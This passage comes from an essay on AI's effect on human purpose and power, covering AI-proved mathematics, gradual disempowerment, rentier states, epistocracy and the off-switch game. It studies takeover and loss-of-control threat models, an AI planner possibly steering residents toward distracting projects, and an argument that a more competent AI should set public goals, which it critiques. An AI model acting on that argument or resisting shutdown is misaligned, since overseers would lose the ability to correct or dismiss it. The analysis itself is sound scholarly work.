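Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, discusses a 1999 essay in which the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people find most of their methods and concepts while trying to prove things. Tao similarly said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that people prize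 the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need new mathematics. Claude's proof is better in this respect than the machine's answers would be, because it contains an argument that people can study. According to McBurnett, a company extended the method to further cases within ten days, though its result still depended on three published theorems.

But AI is also helping with the explaining. Rubinstein wrote his 265-page guide to the proof with Claude and two other AI systems, and its second version still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. Max Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, points out that when Tao explained another AI discovery on his blog, he too was reporting what an AI had told him. Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice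 is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but he has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

Weinreich thinks that for mathematicians, doing mathematics is an end in itself. He compares them to athletes, whose job is less to win than to play their sport well. In his view, a published paper mainly certifies that its author has practised the art and understood something. He doubts that reading machine-made proofs can replace that practice, because people understand best what they have written up themselves. He therefore wants mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. By late September, about 700 people had joined the Association for Human Mathematics, which grew out of his essay.

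The claim that mathematicians have always valued understanding most is only partly convincing. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience agrees that the field is about understanding, but admits that for a century mathematicians have given more prestige to solutions and proofs. If they had always wanted understanding most, they could have rewarded it more.

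Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) take a gentler view in *Mathematics of the Future*. They think mathematics has four functions: discovering truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools and developing people's minds. In their view, only people can fulfil the cultural function, even if AI makes most of the discoveries. Etingof consults for Anthropic, although he says he formed his views before he started.

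Tao, Weinreich, and Etingof and Gerovitch all rely on the same kind of outcome as the marathon runner. An AI system can produce a proof without any mathematician, but it can't make mathematicians understand the proof unless they learn it. This gives them a purpose unless something like Bostrom's brain editing makes learning effortless. Whether society will pay them to pursue it is a separate question. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* suggests that society should reward the judgement needed to tell which results matter, but AI may become good at that too.

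### A goal adopted in order to have one

Suppose the planner notices that people miss their Saturdays and proposes that they restore the old water meadow by hand. The work would take them twenty years, and everyone knows the machines could do it in a week.

In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), the psychologist William James proposed conscripting young men into mines, fishing fleets and road gangs, so that they would learn hardiness and discipline without fighting a war. He chose the work partly for its effect on the workers, but people also needed the coal and the fish, whereas work on the residents' meadow would matter only for its effect on the people doing it.

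In a 1988 essay on the right to work, Jon Elster argued that a government can't give people self-respect by inventing jobs for them, because a job supports self-respect only if somebody values what it produces. For example, a man paid by the council to dig holes is unlikely to feel useful if he learns that the job was created to make him feel that way.

Games are a counterexample, since every player knows that the goal is arbitrary. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains that people can take up a goal temporarily for the sake of the struggle. Friends playing Twister have to try to stay upright for the game to be fun, even though none of them will care tomorrow who fell over. So people can adopt a goal just to have one and still try hard to achieve it. But the friends chose to play and can stop when they like, unlike a conscript or a man who needs the council's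 wages.

How much people work also seems to depend on what happens to the result. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid students to build Lego figures for a fee that fell with each figure. Some students saw their finished figures stand on the desk, while others watched the experimenter take each one apart and hand back the pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average, and the second built 7.2, though nobody needed the figures in either group. The experiment was small and lasted an afternoon at most, but it suggests that people would work harder on a meadow they could walk through than on one that machines dug up every winter.

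The meadow could therefore probably keep some residents engaged for years, especially those who like digging and one another's company. It would be much less likely to engage the whole city or motivate anyone to make a serious sacrifice. People's motivation might also change with time. A woman whose father planted the first willows may feel that she owes it to him to look after them, and the purpose would then no longer be artificial for her.

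The planner could get more people to join by hiding that the machines were available, or by breaking them. Sherif's staff did something similar at the summer camp, where they blocked the water supply and blamed vandals. Such deception might work for years, but most residents would object if they found out. Suits's utopians suggest how they might feel about the time they had already spent.

If the planner is open about all this, it may not matter much that the idea came from an AI. Mathematicians' interest in the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't depend on what they think of Riemann, and a good conjecture from a machine would keep them just as busy. The source matters more when people do something because somebody asked. A father might spend a month building a tree house because his daughter wants *him* to build it. If the planner has no wishes of its own, its request can't give the residents that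 kind of reason, but the pensioners could by saying that they would love to see the meadow again. People also valued sympathetic messages less when they knew that an AI had written them, but the effect may be weaker for a meadow plan, which doesn't express sympathy.

The residents would have more reason to worry about why the planner chose the meadow. It might have predicted that people busy with a twenty-year project would take less interest in the council. They could ask it to publish its reasons and the projects it rejected, and they could vote for a different project. Even then, working on the meadow would give them no bargaining power, because the city doesn't need it and nobody would have to offer them anything to end a strike.

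## How human influence could fade without a takeover

The city's nurses have bargaining power that the volunteers on the meadow lack. If the nurses strike, thousands of old people miss their visits, so the mayor has to negotiate. If machines took over the visits, the nurses could still strike, vote and write to the council, but the mayor would no longer need to reach a settlement quickly.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much the same could happen to nearly everyone. Firms, governments and audiences would replace people with AI a little at a time, usually for sensible reasons. People would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them. The argument makes six claims:

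1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems serving them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will chase the reward more effectively than people did.
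5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

People have implicit influence over an economy when it depends on their work and spending. A woman buying coffee doesn't have to persuade the farmer, the shipper and the barista to think of her. They want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Every modern economy so far has needed workers, so it is hard to tell how much of people's influence comes from their votes and how much from being needed.

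### What rulers need people for

Dean Ball (2026) gave a political version of the argument, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, when he launched the blog of the company's Strategic Futures team in August. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the administration, and taxpayers to fund both. If autonomous weapons, automated offices and taxes on data centres can do these jobs, a ruler may no longer have to bargain with the population. People could lose power while still voting under a constitution that describes them as free.

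Soldiers have sometimes used the power that Ball describes. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

But rulers can need people's labour without serving their interests. White governments in South Africa depended on black workers for decades while denying them the vote. That dependence still gave the workers some leverage. Large strikes in Durban in 1973 showed how much work they could halt. The government legalised black trade unions in 1979, and the unions became an important part of the movement that won the vote in 1994.

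Retired people are a harder case for the argument. They supply little labour, yet many rich democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. So votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners also have allies whose work the state does need, because they have working children and most workers expect to retire. No country has held elections at a time when the state needed nobody's work.

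### The comparison with oil

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most depend on oil revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put every government in this position. A state that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more, but it would lose that reason if it taxed a few AI companies instead.

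Oil states vary widely, though. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The Omani figures are hard to reconcile with *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, which lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

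Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what each ruler feared. Oman's sultan faced a Marxist rebellion when he took power, and spending on the population was a way to keep his throne. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because a government with automated police and soldiers might have much less to fear from a rebellion.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil exporters may have differed from other countries in lasting ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied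 that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies.

Countries that were already democratic seem to do better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

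The evidence from oil supports a weaker claim than the name "intelligence curse" suggests. Government income that doesn't depend on citizens seems dangerous mainly where citizens already have little control over the government. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax office. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it could replace those people too, and because a country can't run out of it.

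### Whether society serves people now

The argument assumes that society mostly gives people what they want, which some critics doubt. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and, after accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted, concluded that average citizens had almost no influence on the outcome. If they are right, ordinary Americans have little political influence for AI to take away.

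Later researchers reanalysed the same data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Average citizens may therefore get much of what they want because richer people happen to want it too. That influence could disappear if the rich came to want land and electricity for data centres.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on the claim that people would be worse off if nobody needed them. They say they don't mean that present systems are just or satisfy everyone. If people have little control now, the argument might even be stronger, because they would find it harder to resist losing the rest.

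### Culture without human hosts

A population's goals come largely from its culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include beliefs, habits, art and news. They treat cultural ideas as spreading from person to person and competing for attention. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of these ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited how harmful they could become.

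A creed that relies on people to spread it can die out if it has too few followers. The Shakers, an American religious movement that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful, because they could grow only by recruiting or adopting outsiders. If AI systems wrote the hymns, ran the website and argued for the creed, the creed could keep spreading after the last Shaker died. So could a creed that was much worse for people than one requiring celibacy.

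AI may also change which ideas spread. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could slip into a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. They posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and later models learned from the articles. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of text could bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. This did little harm, but the character spread partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce.

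*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment starts in culture, because people use the values they learn from it to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. An experiment around the 2020 American election weakens that evidence. Researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and the users became no less polarised. The experiment can't rule out slower effects, or effects on a whole society at once.

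People might keep control of culture as its audience. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post, argues that if people have most of the money, AI systems will have to make what people want to pay for. It also argues that people who choose things that are good for them will visibly do better, and that others will copy them.

One reply was that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can shape demand. People abroad with little money already influence American politics through anonymous accounts. Another commenter doubted that producing the most material would be enough. If 1% of AI-written material defended human interests, that might be enough to fill people's reading time, and they would choose it if they liked it better. The experiments on AI writing assistants give some reason to doubt that argument, since most people didn't notice that the suggestions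 were steering them.

### A state that runs itself

Suppose the planner's supplier builds a large data centre in the city, and taxes on it soon fund most of the council's budget. The council automates the police, and the planner drafts the by-laws and advises the judges who interpret them. Crime falls, the streets are clean and elections take place on time. But the council no longer depends on residents for money, for police officers who might refuse an order, or for clerks who might make an exception for a widow.

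Kulveit and colleagues expect people in national governments to keep their formal authority while their real authority shrinks. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Reviewers would then need more AI to understand what they were reviewing.

The most common objection is that AI that reliably does what the people it serves want, which researchers call *aligned*, would prevent this. If the mayor had an aligned adviser cleverer than any official, it would warn her that she was losing control and help her respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. They would have truthful advisers and every reason to cooperate, so it is hard to see how they would lose power. The post puts the chance that everyone loses power despite aligned AI at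 about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is one person's guess after a couple of days with the paper.

The paper's authors replied that people first have to settle whom the AI is aligned to. If it were loyal to the government as an institution, every official, including the president, might end up just signing papers for it. If it were loyal to the president personally, the country would no longer be a republic. They also pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in the amount or how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't just drift into this position, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

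Leaders already ignore good advice, and companies may not sell much of it. A company might avoid training its models to discuss disempowerment if the subject made its products look bad. An aligned adviser would help the mayor only if she could get one, wanted to hear bad news and still had enough power to act on it.

### Rich without much say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of what happens, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose a city's economy is worth 100 and residents receive 60 of it. If twenty years later it is worth 2,000 and they receive 120, they have twice as much, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%.

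People could produce more music and stories than ever in a world that machines mostly ran. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents had, and communities keep in touch more easily, but the states around them make most of the important decisions about the continent.

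Relative disempowerment could become absolute. The residents with 120 still have to buy land, power and water, and the owners of the other 1,880 can outbid them. Machines might make films and advice almost free while a heated house became unaffordable. This would happen only if the rest of the economy used the same land and power that people need, and nobody blocked those purchases.

This part of the argument assumes that people's share of income will fall, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes. If machines do all the work, their earnings go to the people who own them. Even if AI systems could own property, governments could tax them heavily. The state could also give everyone a one-time grant of shares and legally limit them to spending the returns, so that nobody would have to rely on its generosity every year.

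Owning shares would help, but it is less secure than being needed for one's work. Someone who lives only on shares may starve if the government takes them, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Rich people have also lost ground during rapid change, as in England, where landowners held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and manufacturers later overtook many of them. Most people also own very little. If a few thousand shareholders kept their power, humanity would avoid the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, but this would make little noticeable difference to the residents.

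### When one loss leads to another

People might use one system to correct another. If machines took the nurses' jobs, the nurses could vote for a council that paid them an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the burden onto the council, which would gain economic power over the nurses just as it stopped needing their taxes. Meanwhile, the supplier could spend some of its savings on wages to lobby the council and advertise to residents.

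*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the systems wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they are supposed to be fairly healthy now. The size of the loss depends heavily on the answer. Suppose residents lose 10 points of influence over the economy. This weakens them in politics, so they lose another 5 points in the economy, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. If each loss is as large as the one before, the losses continue until residents have no influence left. But if residents get angry, organise and win back an amount equal to half the loss that remains, the total is 10/(1 + 0.5), or about 7 points. Nobody has measured which of these cases is most realistic.

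Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment consider only feedback that makes things worse and overlook people's resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. Jedlička expects some groups to depend on the AI industry and defend it, while others lose their work and fight it. He also expects China, Europe and the United States to take different paths, so disempowerment might never become global.

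This is a good objection to the idea that human influence would fade smoothly, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made frame-breaking a hanging offence. The writers won because studios still needed scripts, and AI might remove that kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also think that an automated security force could predict and prevent unrest. So resistance is probably most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting. But the loss of influence may be hardest to see then, especially if incomes are rising.

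### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology changes society only as fast as organisations can adapt to it, however quickly the inventions arrive. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of their working hours.

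Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. A growing share of human work would be telling AI what to do and checking the result. Firms would have reason to keep AI under control because customers and regulators punish unsafe products. Driverless cars fit this view fairly well. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner later gave up on the business.

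Anthropic's index of Claude's role in its research shows that parts of the AI industry have since moved faster than the example of electricity suggests. But companies that make AI are more eager and better able to use it than most organisations, so this is weak evidence of how soon a hospital or a tax office will change.

Slow adoption of AI would give people more time, but it wouldn't necessarily change the outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden leap in capability. The claim that people will stay in control matters more, but experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt it. A council's gradual failure to listen to residents would also be harder to notice than a robotaxi dragging someone down the street, and no regulator would step in to stop it.

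### How to tell whether it is happening

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, and counting the major company decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, researchers could compare how much popular material comes from people and from AI. For politics, they could track how complicated laws have become and how well elections and public consultations still change what governments do. Drago and Laine would watch where the state's money comes from. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A high figure is only a reason to look more closely, since Norway is a democracy despite its oil revenue.

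Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations measures a smaller effect, how often individuals hand over their judgement. They suggest how these individual cases could add up across society. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams do better work but express their human members' values less faithfully, a growing share of the economy and culture won't fully reflect the values of the people producing it.

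*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might be lost in military uses of AI before anyone notices. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment and suggests repeating the same measurements over long periods. Predictions are less useful without that definition. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) estimates that people have 15 to 20 years before they can no longer recover their capacity to govern, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These numbers come from his own simulation, not from data about any real government.

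The city might collect figures like these. Some people have proposed combining such measures into a single disempowerment index, which would be easy to publish and compare, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each measure.

| | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Residents satisfied with the city | 61% | 78% |
| City revenue that depends on residents' work and spending | 80% | 25% |
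| Planner's proposals that the council changes | 1 in 8 | 1 in 200 |
| Residents' petitions that change a decision | 1 in 5 | 1 in 40 |
| Time the city could run without the planner | 2 months | 2 days |

An index that weighted satisfaction heavily enough would show an improvement. Most of the other figures also have innocent explanations. The council may change fewer proposals because the planner has got better, and petitions may fail more often because AI has made them easier to write. It would be more alarming if petitions kept failing when most residents supported them and the supplier opposed them.

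Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. This makes the last row of the table the most important. The city could test whether it can still take decisions back by having officials run one department without the planner for a week each year. If the home visits stopped on the second day, residents would know that their right to dismiss the planner had little practical value.

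## Whether greater competence gives AI the right to decide

Suppose the city runs its trial week without the planner. The officials can still run the home visits, but they send two nurses to one street and none to the next, and a widower goes three days without a visit. At the next council meeting, his daughter asks why the city would want to take decisions back from a planner that makes them better.

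Someone could extend her question into an argument for handing over the choice of goals as well as the means:

1. Some public goals are better than others.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system would identify the better ones more reliably than people do.
3. Whoever identifies them more reliably should decide.
4. So such an AI system should decide what the public's goals are.

Few defenders of democracy would reject the first premise, that some goals are better than others. Residents who argue about whether to fund housing or care seem to think one is a better use of the money. If every goal were equally good, the council could decide by drawing lots. The other two premises are more doubtful, and people were arguing about who should decide long before AI.

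### From Plato's ship to government by AI

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. Its owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation, and they call the one man who understands the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thought philosophers should rule the city because they know what is good.

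Plato compared a ruler to a ship's navigator, and wanted the navigator to choose the destination too. The philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the people who hire him choose the port.

David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, calls rule by the wise *epistocracy*, from the Greek word for knowledge. He also discusses John Stuart Mill's milder proposal to give better-educated citizens more votes. Aristotle had replied to Plato that even the wisest person would usually do better by deliberating with the next wisest, much as the best student in a class would score higher on a test with help from the next few. But he made an exception for someone so far ahead that consulting the others would gain nothing. An AI planner might fall under this exception. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to an AI system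 that already outperformed people tended to lower performance.

In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) argues that people are badly equipped to govern. They can keep only about seven unrelated things in mind at once, while a national government has to weigh conditions in nearly 200 countries. They favour their own groups, enjoy political conflict and have to teach each generation the same things again. When a driver dies because she didn't watch for a car coming the wrong way, almost no other drivers learn from it, whereas a network of driverless cars could pass the lesson to every car. Bartlett expects government by AI to make serious mistakes too, but he doesn't think they are a good reason to reject introducing it gradually.

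These are mostly reasons to trust AI with the means. Bartlett sets aside the debate over what good government is and asks only for government that is intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective. A council could govern that way while pursuing any of the city's three priorities.

### When obeying helps

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more careful account of when someone ought to follow another's orders. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, places his answer, the *service conception*, at the centre of current debates about legitimate political authority.

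On this conception, an authority is legitimate for a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. For example, a resident already has reason not to poison her family. If the water board knows much better than she does which wells are safe, she should obey its notice without testing the water herself.

An authority can therefore be legitimate for some people and subjects but not others. Raz suggested that a pharmacologist might not have to defer to the government about drug safety, and that a man who has spent his life beside a river might not have to defer to it about how to look after the river. Similarly, the planner might have authority over most residents about rents but none over an old fisherman about the river's care.

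Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaking program might arrange happier marriages than people do, but few people think they would have a duty to marry the person it chose.

People also need to be able to tell when an authority is reliable. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's directives don't justify her authority if following them reliably is no easier for people than assessing the reasons themselves. He thinks that in a society with deep disagreements, citizens will either have no reason to obey experts habitually or have reason to obey different experts. In the city, a resident can check the planner's rent forecast against next year's rents. But to check its claim that care matters more than housing, she would have to weigh the two herself, which would leave her little need for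 its advice.

It is less clear whether Raz's exception covers public goals. A resident with one vote in a hundred thousand decides very little for herself, and she already lives with other people's choices. If the exception applies, it is probably because residents have a reason to decide *together*, and the marriage example doesn't establish that they have one.

### Experts and bosses

Estlund thinks that being wiser than everyone else doesn't by itself give a planner the right to decide for them. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he puts the objection as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A man's neighbour may know much better than he does what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to empty his fridge.

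The argument that greater competence gives AI the right to decide lacks a principle connecting expertise to authority. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. In his example, someone who doubts that the pope has special moral knowledge isn't crazy or vicious, even if she is wrong, so that knowledge can't justify the pope's ruling her.

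Estlund accepts that education generally helps people govern well, but says educated people might have other faults that cancel the benefit. If the people who sought education happened to be more racist than everyone else, giving them extra votes could make decisions worse. A resident could admit that the planner forecasts well and still have a similar doubt about it. She doesn't know what its supplier rewarded during training, and some of its faults may not show up in its forecasts.

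The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that a panel of economists that stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority, and that if it is arrogant to give orders because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to do so without knowing better. Estlund answered in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he had never denied there could be legitimate bosses. He thinks the question of what makes someone boss sometimes has a good answer.

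Thomas Mulligan makes a more damaging objection. He argues that reasonable people can object to every plausible form of government, including democracy, so Estlund's test would rule them all out. A resident who thinks her neighbours are too ignorant to have power over her could reasonably object to equal voting, even though it has the advantage that nobody has to agree on who is wise.

Jason Brennan, a modern defender of epistocracy, tries to avoid the fallacy. He claims that incompetent people should not have power over others, which is different from saying that experts should. A defendant can object to jurors who slept through his trial without claiming that the best lawyer in town should decide his case. Caplan calls this reply clever in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*.

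Brennan's reply gives less support to government by AI than it might seem to, because it sets a minimum standard of competence. Jurors who listened carefully can meet that standard even if a machine would have weighed the evidence better. The residents don't become incompetent when the city buys a more capable planner. Brennan thinks many voters are already incompetent, but he would need to show this from how they vote.

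Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Estlund's argument doesn't block every kind of epistocracy. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, he suggests that greater expertise might also fail to justify greater authority because the available options may depend on who chooses. Suppose the planner's best care plan is worth 80 because residents go along with it grudgingly, while a clumsier plan they chose themselves is worth 90 because hundreds of them volunteer. The city would then do better if the residents chose, even though the planner is better at choosing.

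### The value of governing oneself

Some people would want to govern themselves even if it made the results worse. Manuel Quezon, who campaigned for Philippine independence from the United States, said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans.

One argument for letting people make their own laws, even when AI is more competent, is that doing so is part of living their own lives, as choosing a career is for an adult. This argument applies better to a people as a whole than to each person in it. A resident who has lost every vote for twenty years may feel that the city's laws are no more her own than an AI planner's would be.

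Another explanation is equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it prevents some people from being subordinate to others. Filipinos had this complaint about American rule, however well Americans governed. But the complaint may not apply to an AI planner that no person controls, because it wouldn't put any resident above another. Whether residents would be subordinate to the planner depends partly on its moral standing. If its supplier could change its priorities, though, residents would be subordinate to the supplier.

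Some evidence suggests that people value control for its own sake. In an experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), most participants valued the right to make a decision at more than it was worth to them in better outcomes. But they were deciding about their own payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would give up for a tiny share in a public decision. It also doesn't show whether they were right to value control so highly.

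Even if self-government has value in itself, people could give up too much for it. Quezon's remark is much less attractive if "hell" means a famine. Self-government seems to matter most when all the options are decent, as with housing, research and care, and least when one of them would leave arsenic in the water supply.

### Delegation and surrender

People who favour handing decisions over to AI can point out that democracies already let unelected experts make important decisions. The Bank of England, for example, has set Britain's interest rates since 1997, and voters can't overrule it.

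Elected ministers set the inflation target that the Bank of England has to meet. The Bank's governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point, the Treasury can give the Bank orders in an emergency, and Parliament can repeal the whole arrangement. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) distinguish a government's politics, which includes who decides and how they are selected, from its administration. They add that the two are hard to separate, but setting interest rates to meet someone else's target is mostly administration, whereas AI rule would hand over the politics too.

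Constitutional courts are a better example for people who want to let AI set a society's goals, because judges come close to setting goals when they decide what "equality" or "liberty" requires. But people can still amend the constitution and elect politicians who appoint different judges, and courts depend on others to carry out their rulings.

People can revoke a delegation in practice only if they can dismiss the agent by a means it doesn't control, can tell when to do so, and can manage without it afterwards. The city showed in its trial week that it could manage without the planner, though not very well. If the city lacks any of these three abilities, it has surrendered the decision, even if its charter still lets it dismiss the planner.

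The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, traditionally for no more than six months. In 44 BC Julius Caesar accepted the office for life. The senators who wanted to remove him had no legal way to do so, and they stabbed him to death about a month later.

However, a delegation that is too easy to revoke may be useless. Governments made central banks independent partly so that ministers couldn't cut interest rates just before an election. The planner might need similar protection to finish a flood barrier that takes twenty years. The city could require two votes, a year apart, to dismiss it. Residents would then have to keep a bad planner for at least a year, but they could still dismiss it if they had misjudged what it was good at.

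### Being good at reaching goals

The skill that lets an AI get ambulances to patients sooner could also be used to keep ambulances out of poor districts. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the general point that greater skill at making decisions won't lead machines to make better ones if their objectives differ from ours.

In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund points out that political questions are moral as well as empirical. He suggests that his morally wise mother might perform better overall than economists, though he doesn't think this would entitle her to rule either.

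Competence provides some evidence about goals. People often choose a goal because of a factual mistake, which a better forecaster could correct. What people want is also partly a factual question, and Russell proposes that machines learn the answer from evidence such as what people choose, ask for and leave undone.

But a machine can misread that evidence. If it saw someone lose a game of chess and assumed that she never made mistakes, it would conclude that she had wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, so the planner would have to choose between the preferences residents have now and the ones they will have in ten years.

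Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas slightly above that of a well-known newspaper ethics columnist. This gives some support to the claim that AI could identify better goals, but the participants may have been rating partly how well the advice was written.

### The off-switch game

Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when such a machine would let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, the machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. It aims to do what is best for her, but only she knows how much the plan is worth to her. If she never makes a mistake, the machine can't do worse by waiting, because she will allow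 a good plan and stop a bad one.

A simplified version with numbers shows what happens when she does make mistakes. Suppose the planner is considering closing the city's night clinic to pay for more home visits. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would be worth +10 to the residents and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20, because it doesn't know how much they value having somewhere to go at three in the morning. Keeping the clinic open is worth 0. If the planner acts alone, it can expect

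0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it defers to the mayor, she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the closure is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.3 × ε × 20 = 7 − 13ε

which is more than 1 as long as ε is below about 0.46. The more confident the planner is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate from her.

| Chance that the closure is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is better if the mayor errs less than |
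|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13ε | 46% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |

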